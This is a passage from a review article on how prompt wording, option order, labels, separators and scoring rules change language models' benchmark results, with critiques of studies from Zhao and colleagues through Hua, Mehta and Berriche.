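*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) applies the method to medicine, where a changed answer could hurt someone. It uses MedMCQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions across the medical specialties, to test models including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three trained on medical text (ClinicalBERT, BioBERT and BioLlama3). Alkaeed replaced medical terms with synonyms, rearranged sentences and, in a separate set of attacks, inserted misleading information. The models, including those trained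 on medical text, were mostly robust to simple synonyms but often failed when the sentence structure changed or the context was misleading.

In one example, the model must give the most likely diagnosis for a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest, in JSON with two named fields. With the original wording, it correctly answers chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. With different vocabulary in the prompt, it gives the same diagnosis but renames the fields, so software that looks for the original names would not find the answer. With a different sentence structure, it answers pulmonary oedema, which is fluid in the lungs and calls for different treatment.

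All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the example doesn't show how often a current model would make the same mistake. Alkaeed selected replacement terms with a program that finds medical synonyms and a measure of word similarity. "Fever" became "pyrexia", which means the same thing, but "auscultation", the act of listening to the chest, became "stethoscope", which is the instrument. A doctor would probably guess what the sentence with "stethoscope" meant, but the edit changed its literal meaning, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily show that a model is sensitive to formatting.

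## Experiments on the order and labels of options and examples

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question keeps every word, so it doesn't damage sentences or introduce paraphrases whose meaning could be disputed. If a model keeps choosing the same position after the options move, something other than their content determined the choice.

Reordering the options alone can't distinguish position bias from label bias. A model that answers "A" whichever planet is listed there may favour the first position or the token "A". When the labels run in alphabetical order, the first option is always labelled "A", so a researcher has to move labels and contents independently. The table shows what three imaginary models would pick in the planet question.

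| Layout | Always takes the first option | Always takes "A" | Knows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Venus, (B) Mercury | Venus | Venus | Mercury |
| (A) Mercury, (B) Venus | Mercury | Mercury | Mercury |
| (B) Venus, (A) Mercury | Venus | Mercury | Mercury |
| (B) Mercury, (A) Venus | Mercury | Venus | Mercury |

The two biased models behave identically in the first two layouts but differently in the last two. Real models mix these tendencies, and researchers estimate the strength of each from many questions.

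### The order of worked examples

Early experiments varied the order of examples in few-shot prompts. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed GPT-3 four film reviews labeled positive or negative and asked it to label a new one. Reordering the four reviews could raise the 2.7-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 54%, near chance, to 93%. With only two examples, swapping them lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

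Zhao and colleagues traced this to three biases. Majority-label bias favours the label that occurs most often among the examples. Recency bias favours the label nearest the end, and it can outweigh majority-label bias. After three positive reviews followed by one negative, GPT-3 called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Common-token bias favours words that are frequent in the training text. When GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 equally common topics, it answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

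Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that the order of examples affected models of every size they tried by a similar amount. An order that worked well for one model did not work well for another. To choose an order without labelled data, they had the model write artificial test questions and used the entropy of its predictions on them (a measure of how evenly the predictions are spread). Later models have the same problem, and *Order Matters* (2025) reports that strong examples often give weak results when they are badly ordered.

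### Label bias in multiple-choice questions

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models by moving the correct answer to the same position in every question. On MMLU, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 53% with the original order, 68% with every correct answer at A and 41% with every correct answer at D. With the correct answers at A, it scored higher than GPT-3.5, which had led by 14 points with the original order.

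Zheng and colleagues tested whether models favour certain option labels or certain positions. They computed a model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, then took the standard deviation of the four accuracies, which is 0 for a model that favours no label. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU it was 5.5 points. They then shuffled the labels, so that the options might run B, D, A, C. If the model had mainly favoured certain positions, shuffling would have spread that preference evenly over the letters and the standard deviation would have fallen sharply, but it only fell to 5.1. When they removed the labels altogether, it fell to 1.0. They concluded that label bias was the main cause and that position bias was present but irregular. Some models, including the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, still showed a marked imbalance without labels.

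The shuffling is better evidence than the removal of the labels, because removing them also changed how the models answered. GPT-3.5 had to write out the option in full, and for the open models Zheng and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole options instead of letters. *Look at the Text* (2024) raises a related doubt, that a bias in the first token's probability may not carry over to the answer an instruction-tuned model writes.

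Simple prompting did not reduce the imbalance much. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them fairly raised the imbalance from 5.5 to 6.1, and asking it to think step by step lowered it only to 4.5.

### Two ways to divide out a bias

Contextual calibration, the remedy of Zhao and colleagues, measures the bias by asking the model an empty question. It has three steps.

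1. Replace the question with a string such as "N/A", keep the rest of the prompt, and record the probability $p_i^{\text{empty}}$ of each answer $i$.
2. Ask the real question and record $p_i$.
3. Divide, and rescale the results to add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i / p_i^{\text{empty}}}{\sum_j p_j / p_j^{\text{empty}}}.$$

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3 when "N/A" replaces the question, and 0.6 and 0.4 when it sees the real question. Dividing the second pair by the first gives 0.86 for A and 1.33 for B, or 0.39 and 0.61 after rescaling to sum to 1. The answer changes from A to B because the real question lowered A's probability and raised B's.

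Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty inputs, but calibrating with even a random string of letters raised accuracy on film reviews from 66.5% to 79.3%. With the largest GPT-3 and four examples, calibration raised accuracy on sorting news stories from 61% to 86% and cut the standard deviation between sets of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3. On film reviews, where the same model already scored 93.6%, calibration added less than a point.

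PriDe, the method of Zheng and colleagues, estimates the bias from real questions. It assumes that the probability of a label is proportional to a prior preference for the label times the model's belief in the content beside it:

$$P(\text{label } i) \propto \pi_i \times c(\text{option beside label } i).$$

For a question with $n$ options, PriDe rotates the contents through the labels, so that each option stands beside each label once. Let $P_r(i)$ be the probability of label $i$ in rotation $r$. The geometric mean over the rotations is

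$$g_i = \Big(\prod_{r=1}^{n} P_r(i)\Big)^{1/n}.$$

Every label is paired with every option, so the beliefs about content contribute the same factor to each $g_i$. Normalizing cancels that factor and leaves the prior, $\pi_i = g_i / \sum_j g_j$.

Suppose a model gives A 0.8 and B 0.2 on a question with two options, then 0.5 and 0.5 after the options' contents are swapped. The geometric means are $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.5} = 0.63$ for A and $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.32$ for B, so the model's prior is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. PriDe averages such priors over a small share of the test, for example 5%, and divides the probabilities on the remaining questions by that average. If the average is also 2/3 and 1/3, a later question with 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B gives 0.9 and 1.2 after division, or shares of 0.43 and 0.57, and the answer changes from A to B. Each later question needs only one run, whereas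 rotating the options would take $n$ runs for a question with $n$ options.

The labels stay in their usual order during the rotation, so the prior includes both position bias and label bias, and PriDe does not need to separate them. Zheng and colleagues found that a prior estimated in one subject worked reasonably well in others. PriDe mostly changed low-confidence answers, usually replacing them with the model's previous second choice.

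Both methods treat the bias as a constant factor independent of the content. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested them on tasks where a model rates texts on a scale, such as 1 for "very negative" to 5 for "very positive". They reversed the numbering and counted how often the model's verdict changed. With the small open model Qwen3 8B, the share of changed verdicts rose by 0.7 percentage points with PriDe and by 3.3 with contextual calibration. One likely reason is that the model has learned the convention that 5 is the best rating, and a constant factor per label cannot remove this link between label and meaning.

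### Option order in models of 2025 and 2026

In recent models, reordering changes anywhere from almost none to a large share of the answers, and much of that variation seems to depend on the model's confidence. Ku shuffled the options of 1,037 law school admission questions. Accuracy went from 98.8% to 98.7% for GPT-5, from 97.9% to 98.0% for Claude Opus 4 and from 98.6% to 98.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Shuffling changed whether the answer was correct on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for the six larger models, and on 25% and 30% for the two small distilled models.

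Ku attributes the changes in the small models to chance because gains and losses were about equal, but a position bias would also produce that balance if the shuffle moved correct answers into the favoured slot as often as out of it. Two other results support Ku's explanation better. The models chose the five letters about equally often, and when Ku gave the small models the same prompt five times, they gave the same answer every time on fewer than half of the questions.

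As in Ku's test of different prompts, the large models' near-perfect scores could hide a bias. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Tamba, who tried every order of the options on four commercial models and could detect position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. The paper also reports, from 41 model versions and 12 tests, that how often answers change varies with accuracy and uncertainty, while bias towards particular labels varies with the prior that PriDe estimates. A model can therefore have a strong label bias that rarely changes its answers. In *Maya a1* (2026), the open model Gemma 4 31B changed its answer under rotation on at most 2.4% of the items in three small classification sets, where it was right at least 96% of the time.

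Hiding the question can reveal a model's preference for certain answer positions, because the model can no longer be certain which answer is correct. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tests this with items from the Ukrainian qualifying exam for judges. The model sees four legal statements without the question and must guess which one is the correct answer. Each of 400 items appeared four times, with the correct answer in each slot once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last slot 45% of the time and the first 8%, so its accuracy was 65% when the correct answer came last and 12% when it came first. GPT-5.6 chose the slots almost evenly and scored about 50% wherever the correct answer appeared.

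If a model ignored the content of the options, its accuracy with the answer in a given slot would equal the rate at which it chose that slot, and the four accuracies would add up to 100%. In the same data, Claude's added up to 143% and GPT-5.6's to 201%, so both recognised many correct statements without the question, although Claude also strongly preferred the end of the list.

The experiment also replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic letters and with digits. Claude chose the first slot 9% to 10% of the time with all three, which suggests position bias rather than the label bias that Zheng and colleagues found in older models. The labels had some influence, because the rate for the last slot ranged from 31% with digits to 48% with Cyrillic letters. But the labels were always in their natural order, so a preference for the last label in any series would look the same as a preference for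 the last slot. When the question was visible, changing the labels moved the accuracy of Claude, GPT-5.6 and Amazon's Nova Pro by less than three points.

The effects return in tasks that call for fine judgement, even when nothing is hidden. Wang and colleagues gave ten recent models 200 film reviews to rate on the five-level scale, with 25 worked examples in the prompt. They reversed the numbering, reordered the examples, and moved all or half of the examples after the review to be rated. The first three columns give the percentage of reviews whose rating changed under greedy decoding, for six of the models. The last two columns come from sampling at a temperature of 0.7.

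| Model | Numbering reversed | Examples reordered | Examples moved | Same prompt twice (sampled) | Numbering reversed (sampled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5 | 18.0 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5 | 18.0 | 32.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 13.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.5 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0 | 30.5 | 34.0 | 16.0 | 21.0 |
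| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5 | 33.0 | 39.4 | 6.0 | 18.5 |

Reversing the numbers changed significantly more ratings than repeating the prompt did for six of the ten models, but not for the other four, which include Grok and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Wang and colleagues attribute every change under greedy decoding to the rearrangement, but they measured the baseline from repeated prompts only with sampling and only for the numbering. The columns for examples also count a review as changed if any of several arrangements altered its rating, so each review has more chances to be counted.

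Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 26 points of accuracy when all the examples came after the review it had to rate. The model may have misread the task, because a prompt that ends with 25 rated reviews makes it less clear which review still needs a rating. The changes from reversing the numbering are harder to dismiss, although many of these reviews must lie close to the border between two levels. When Wang and colleagues cut the scale from five levels to three for Qwen3 8B, accuracy rose by 25 points and the share of ratings that changed with the numbering fell by 16 points.

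The direction of the bias varies by model. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) lists the five scores of a grading scale in different orders and finds that GPT-OSS-20B favours the score listed first, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 27B favour the one listed last, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B favours no position. Averaging a judge's scores over balanced orders evens out this bias, but it brought the scores closer to human ones only for judges whose bias was strong to begin with.

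Having a model reason in writing before it answers does not reliably reduce position bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four models with eight or nine billion parameters on choices that had no correct answer. When the models had to explain their reasoning first, the estimated position bias grew in three of them and reversed direction in the fourth.

### Label styles in questions about images

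The style of option labels can affect results even when the order of the options is controlled. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) gave models questions about pictures and rotated the options to neutralise their order. They combined four kinds of label (capitals, small letters, digits and Roman numerals) with four ways of punctuating them and three ways of separating the options, giving 48 formats. Switching between two of these formats moved the open model LLaVA-OV from second-last to first among seven models on one test, a difference of nearly 50 points.

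Tokenization is part of the cause. Some models' tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the token "A" that the model has to produce never appears in the prompt. Formats with this defect lowered scores by an average of 43 points for LLaVA-1.5, 31 for LLaVA-OV and 18 for Qwen2-VL, but did not lower them for Phi-4 or Qwen2.5-VL. Scores varied least for Gemma 3, whose tokenizer always keeps the letter separate. The names of Greek letters are rare as option labels, yet they worked better than digits or Roman numerals in the two models tested, so familiarity with the labels does not fully explain the differences.

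Scores from newer commercial models varied much less. On a test of fine visual detail, GPT-5.2-nano scored between 57.2% and 61.4% across the 48 formats, while the larger GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% and did better than nano in every format.

### The separator between examples

The examples in a few-shot prompt are usually separated by a line break. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried each of 30 characters as the separator and changed nothing else. The table gives the spread in points on MMLU and ARC.

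| Model | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 |

Su and colleagues could put any of the three smaller models first on MMLU by choosing the character that separates the examples in the prompt. Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to this choice. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores varied by 29 points for the smaller Llama and 40 for the larger.

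GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, from 79% with "@" to 33% with a question mark. Its average over all 30 characters was 69%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark accounts for more than half of that variance. Placed directly after the answer to an example, a question mark turns "B" into "B?", which looks like doubt about the answer. Gemma 2 also did worst with this character. GPT-4o's spread therefore reflects the effect of this one separator more than the effect of separators in general, but the differences among the smaller models are too large to dismiss in this way.

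Adding a line to the prompt that names the separator raised average accuracy in every model Su and colleagues tested this way, by 14 points for Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU and by 26 for Llama 3.1 70B on CommonsenseQA. This suggests that part of the loss came from uncertainty about where each example ended. Su and colleagues present the result as a gain in robustness, but a higher average does not by itself mean that accuracy varies less from one separator to another.

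## Experiments that change the scoring instead of the prompt

Most of the experiments described so far used a fixed rule to score the model's output. If the rule accepts only one phrasing and a new template changes how the model phrases a correct answer, the score falls even though the answer is still right. Hua and colleagues argue that this accounts for much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature. They gave models the same questions in 12 templates and scored the replies twice, once with the usual rules and once with a model judge, a language model that decides whether a reply matches the correct answer in meaning.

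### How a correct answer loses marks

NarrativeQA, a set of questions about novels and film scripts, shows the problem at its simplest. The usual rule compares the words of the reply with the words of a reference answer. Precision $P$ is the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply, and the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

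If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", half the words in each answer appear in the other, so the score is 0.5. A template that leads the model to write numbers as words would halve its score on such questions.

Multiple-choice tests are usually scored by log-likelihood, a method Sclar and colleagues also used. The model writes nothing, and the most probable of the permitted answers counts as its choice. One of the 12 templates specifies a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", while another ends with "Response:". After the first template, a model that follows instructions will begin with "I". Suppose it would choose B in a full reply, but its first-token probabilities are 0.99 for "I", 0.0002 for A and 0.0001 for B. Comparing only the letters' probabilities would then record A as the answer. Something like this probably explains the worst scores in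 the experiment, which were no better than guessing.

### The case for an artifact

Hua and colleagues tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash), all with greedy decoding. The multiple-choice tests were ARC, GPQA and OpenbookQA (elementary science), and the others were NarrativeQA, MATH (competition problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and was told not to answer the question itself.

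Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the models also varied less across templates. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between templates, with the same models in both columns.

| Test | Models | Usual rules | Model judge |
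|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama 3.1 and 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

ARC is the most favourable case. On GPQA, model rankings from different templates had a correlation of only 0.50 even with the judge. With four models, swapping two separate pairs of neighbours gives 0.6, and moving one model down two places gives 0.4, so the typical disagreement between two templates was between these. Hua and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 for GPQA with all seven models. Adding three clearly stronger models raises the figure because nearly every template ranks them at the top, but it doesn't make the order of the weaker four more reliable.

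Results on MATH were stable without a judge. Its scoring program simplifies algebraic expressions and checks whether two are equivalent, so it accepts a correct answer in many forms. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that good rules work as well as a judge. The MATH templates also varied less than the others. They differ in little more than a heading such as "Task:" or "Problem:" and the choice of worked examples, which show the model what form of answer to give.

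The same point limits how far the argument applies to earlier findings. Several of the multiple-choice templates ask for a full sentence, which log-likelihood scoring of the options cannot take into account, so the template and the scoring were likely to conflict. Sclar and colleagues included worked examples in their prompts that showed the expected kind of answer, which makes such a conflict less likely. Their spreads also grew when they scored written output, though they scored it with a rigid rule.

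Hua and colleagues also tested two older chat models. Using the judge cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 3.9 to 1.0 for the first Mistral 7B. They conclude that most of the apparent weakness in older models was never real, so recent models did not fix it. The results support this for chat models under templates like these, although 1.8 points is still more than three times Gemma 2's standard deviation on ARC.

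### Whether the judge can be trusted

A judge that passed everything would also produce stable scores, so stability alone doesn't show that the judge was right. To check the judge, three students labelled 3,600 replies by hand, using one model per test and 50 questions from each test in all 12 templates. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the students' majority verdict was 0.92 overall. It was lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, but the students' agreement with each other was only slightly higher there (0.69).

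Replacing the judge with GPT-4o-mini hardly changed the results on ARC, except for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The standard deviation of Gemini's accuracy was 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 2.0 points when Gemini judged itself. Decoding was greedy, so the replies should have been identical under both judges. A model judge can remove variation, but here Gemini's judging seems to have added most of the 2.0 points.

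Judges are much less steady when they have no correct answer to compare with. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) repeated the same judging set-up three times on Arena-Hard, where the judge picks the better of two replies to an open request. The totals were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but on average 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between runs. In a small test with ten questions and two judges, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also found that rewording the judging instructions reversed the preferred reply in 5 of 20 cases. The judge in the experiment by Hua and colleagues had the much easier task of matching a reply to a known answer, so neither result undermines it. But the results do mean that the remedy can't simply be carried over to essays or advice.

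### Stable averages and unstable answers

The hand labels also test the conclusion, because they depend on neither the rigid rules nor the judge. The table gives the share of questions on which the reply was right in all 12 templates or wrong in all 12.

| Test | Model | Same verdict in all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC | Gemma 2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 | 80% |
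| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA | Gemma 2 | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

Hua and colleagues describe these rates as high and conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. But on 27% of the questions, and on nearly half of those from GPQA, at least one template changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. The GPQA figure comes from only 50 questions, so its margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

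All 12 templates agreeing is a strict standard, and a user who rephrases a request once faces a smaller risk. The published agreement scores put a limit on it. Fleiss' kappa, here with the templates as raters, relates the chance $d$ that two templates disagree about a question to the overall accuracy $p$:

$$d = (1-\kappa)\cdot 2p(1-p) \le \frac{1-\kappa}{2}.$$

Kappa was 0.67 for GPQA, so two randomly chosen templates disagreed on at most 16% of its questions. For the six tests together, kappa was 0.81, so they disagreed on at most 9%.

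Changes on this scale are compatible with Gemma 2's very steady average on ARC if they go in no consistent direction. The model was right about 90% of the time and kappa was 0.77, which makes $d$ about 4%. Two templates would therefore disagree on about 48 of the 1,172 questions in the full ARC-Challenge test. If the changes went in random directions, most would cancel, and the two totals would typically differ by about seven questions. That corresponds to a standard deviation across templates of 0.4 points, close to the 0.5 that Hua and colleagues measured.

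Scoring answers only as right or wrong also hides changes from one wrong answer to another, so the model kept the same answer on at most 52% of questions. These hidden changes may be common on a hard test such as GPQA.

*Same Question, Different Answers* provides later and larger-scale evidence of the same pattern, but it rewords the question instead of changing the template. It tests 13 models on four sets of free-form questions, with deterministic decoding. For the factual tests, four model judges labelled each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a label counted only if at least three agreed. Average accuracy over the rewordings mostly stayed within five points of accuracy on the original wording.

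GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on SimpleQA with the original wording and averaged 37.4% over all wordings, but it answered only 25.0% of the questions correctly in every wording. It therefore missed about a third of the questions it had got right in the original wording when they were worded in at least one other way. For the small model Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, the most common label across wordings differed from the label for the original wording on 23% of the questions, yet accuracy was 16.9% under both. In the detailed results, about 5.7% of the questions went from right to wrong and another 5.7% from wrong to right, so these changes cancelled out. The other half of the changes were between a wrong answer and no attempt, which does not affect accuracy.

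The results on school maths are less convincing, because part of the stronger models' apparent instability came from faulty paraphrases. GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of GSM8K questions right in the original wording, but only 70.0% right in every wording. Human checkers disagreed with the automatic equivalence check on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they read, and each question had about eight paraphrases. If 5% of the paraphrases changed the problem and the errors were spread at random, about a third of the questions would have at least one faulty version. Average accuracy also fell by three to six points in nearly every model, weak or strong, as it would if some problems had become unanswerable. When GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase, the share of questions on which GPT-4.1's usual verdict differed from its original one fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. That share halved for GPT-4.1-mini, but the small models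 barely improved.

### Replies that a program cannot read

Hua and colleagues infer from the difference between two scores that the rules missed correct answers. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measures the failure directly by recording how often the scoring program could extract any answer. The experiment put 200 questions from each of seven tests into five wrappers, templates that differ mainly in the answer format they request: the bare answer, a JSON object, labelled fields, labelled fields between markers, or reasoning followed by an answer. Four models answered each version five times, for 140,000 replies. Mehta also padded the prompts with spaces to make their lengths similar.

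The table shows the difference between the best and worst wrapper in accuracy and in the share of readable replies. Both differences are in percentage points, averaged over the tests.

| Model | Spread in accuracy | Spread in readable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

With the JSON wrapper, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its replies with a code fence (a line of symbols that marks the start of a block of code). The program could read only 2.8% of them, and accuracy was 0.7%. A program that removed the fence first would presumably have recovered many correct answers.

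Across all combinations of model, test and wrapper, and after adjustment for each, a ten-point rise in the share of readable replies was associated with a rise of about eight points in accuracy. Mehta takes this as evidence that unreadable replies cause most of the differences. Much of the relationship is arithmetic, since an unreadable reply scores zero and a model that is right in 80% of its readable replies must gain eight points of accuracy for every ten points of replies that become readable. But that arithmetic is also how a format that produces unreadable replies lowers a score, and the size of the two spreads leaves little doubt that this happened to Phi-4 and Gemma 2.

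Mehta also found that some wrappers gave higher accuracy even when nearly all replies were readable, and suggested that format can affect the reasoning itself. The evidence for this is thin. The clearest case is Qwen2.5's 2.4-point difference, and chance could explain much of it, because the models often answered differently when given the same prompt again. Replies were also limited to 24 tokens, which left almost no room for the reasoning requested in one of the wrappers.

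The problem persists in newer models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audits eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It distinguishes re-scoring, which applies a new rule to stored replies, from re-generation, which produces new replies. Only re-scoring isolates the effect of the rule, because the replies stay the same. In one re-scoring comparison, a security model called Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its reply had to match the answer exactly and 80.0% when the reply only had to begin with it.

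How a benchmark treats unreadable replies can matter just as much. On a task of finding the type of weakness behind a software flaw, the program could read only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 replies, and both were correct. The benchmark leaves unreadable replies out of the total, so the model's official score was 100%, but it would have been 0.2% if they had counted as wrong. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts, settings and scoring, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

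The audit also found a problem with the prompt template in the CyberMetric benchmark, which shows the desired answer format with a literal placeholder. Of the ten models, two mostly returned nothing, one copied the placeholder, and one continued the instructions instead of answering. Removing the placeholder restored normal replies in all four. A better scoring rule could not have fixed these failures, because there was no answer to find.

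### When two scoring methods disagree

Berriche and colleagues consider neither log-likelihood scoring nor scoring from written answers better in general, and the audit found large gaps in both directions. On RedSage-Bench, a large multiple-choice test of security knowledge, Gemma 4 scored 86.6% by log-likelihood and 45.7% when a program extracted the letter from its written answer, a gap of 41 points. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by log-likelihood and 85.9% from written answers. These two models are extremes, since the median gap across the eight models compared was only 2.8 points. Gemma 4's low score from written answers may be another extraction failure, because the program looked for fixed patterns and Gemma 4 rose five places on this benchmark under the standardised procedure, which uses a model to extract the answers.

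Unreadable replies can't explain every disagreement, however. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) had Qwen3 8B judge whether products were relevant to search queries in ESCI, an Amazon data set, using ten wordings of the instruction. One scoring method used the label the model wrote, "Relevant" or "Irrelevant", and the other used the label with the higher probability. Choi measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten wordings, in percentage points, before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with one of two instructions.

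| Scoring method | Before | After, first instruction | After, second instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written label | 1.21 | 1.41 | 1.71 |
| More probable label | 1.36 | 1.19 | 1.38 |

The model became more sensitive to wording when scored by the labels it wrote, but slightly less sensitive or unchanged when scored by label probabilities. The results differed even though 99.8% of the written labels were valid and the two methods agreed on average accuracy to within a third of a point. One possible cause is that a written label depends on the most probable token at each step, while the probability method multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a label, so the two can differ when the model is nearly undecided.

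The differences are too small to show whether sensitivity rose or fell. The accuracies before fine-tuning are all multiples of 1/600, which suggests a test of 600 items, where 0.2 points is about one item. Choi gives no confidence intervals for this comparison and trained only three versions for each instruction. Still, effects of a few tenths of a point can depend on the scoring method, which is a reason for caution about comparisons of models before and after training, including Choi's own.

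### How much of the sensitivity is scoring

Scoring explains most of the very large swings in total scores when a chat model sees the same undamaged question in different templates. Gemma 2's 28-point spread on ARC shrank to half a point when a judge scored the answers, and Phi-4's 76-point spread coincided with the scorer's failure to read almost all of its JSON replies. Spreads this large should count as evidence about a model only if the researcher also reports the share of readable replies or has checked a sample by hand. The same doubt applies to the Brittlebench scores that fell below chance.

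However, individual answers still changed when people did the marking. These changes seem to be concentrated where the model is unsure, as the contrast between ARC and GPQA suggests. Hua and colleagues also tested a narrow range of prompt changes. Their templates reword the instructions and relabel the options but never damage the words of a question, reword it or move the correct answer to another position, so their results cannot show that sensitivity to those changes is an artifact.

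Whether an unreadable reply is the scorer's fault or the model's depends on what the test is meant to measure. None of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks is meant to test whether a model follows a format, so a mark lost to formatting is a measurement error. But Mehta's JSON wrapper explicitly told the models not to use Markdown, and Phi-4 still used Markdown code fences. A person would find the answer in its reply at once, but a program that expects bare JSON would stop with an error.

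## Experiments on opinions, values and conduct

Accuracy scores can't detect the effect of formatting on opinion questions because, unlike factual questions, these have no correct answer. Suppose a new layout changes a model's answer from "agree" to "disagree" on whether freer markets make freer people. A researcher who used only the first layout would report that the model favours free markets, and one who used only the second would report the opposite. Tests of conduct have the same problem. When an AI agent must either obey its operator or stop a chemical leak, the wording of the scenario may have determined its choice.

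### The same changes on factual and belief-style questions

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, applied the same prompt changes to three datasets with answer keys (MMLU, ARC and CulturalBench, which tests facts about cultures) and three that ask for opinions or values (the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and items from the World Values Survey). Instruction-tuned models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) had to pick one labelled option at temperature 0. The table gives consistency, the share of a question's versions that received the most common answer. Consistency equals one minus the variation ratio of Lu and colleagues.

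| Kind of change | Belief-style | Factual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.933 | 0.938 | 0.005 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.928 | 0.943 | 0.015 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.917 | 0.938 | 0.021 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.888 | 0.938 | 0.050 |
| Option labels | 0.771 | 0.827 | 0.057 |
| Format | 0.743 | 0.873 | 0.130 |
| Option order | 0.328 | 0.485 | 0.157 |
| Average | 0.787 | 0.849 | 0.062 |

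The figures for option order look too low. Even small recent models answer about 90% of ARC questions correctly, and a model that chose the correct answer that often in every order would score far above 0.485. Kamal and colleagues describe converting substituted labels back to the original options, but not doing the same for shuffled options. If they compared the letters chosen rather than the content of the options, even a perfectly consistent model would look inconsistent. Without option order, the averages are 0.91 and 0.86, and most of the remaining gap comes from format and labels. Replacing words with near-synonyms changed answers to opinion questions barely more than answers to factual ones.

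The scales may explain part of the remaining gap, because a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a full change of answer, and factual questions have no options that close in meaning. The pattern also differs between model families. In Qwen, the kind of prompt change made the most difference on ARC and the least on the Political Compass Test.

### Political and social surveys

Researchers gave political questionnaires to chatbots well before anyone had established how much the answers depended on presentation. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 studies that used the Political Compass Test, which asks whether the respondent agrees or disagrees with 62 propositions and offers no neutral option. Ten of the 12 studies used prompts meant to force a choice. Without such a prompt, all ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested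 often declined to choose, and GPT-4 mostly declined even when told to pick an option.

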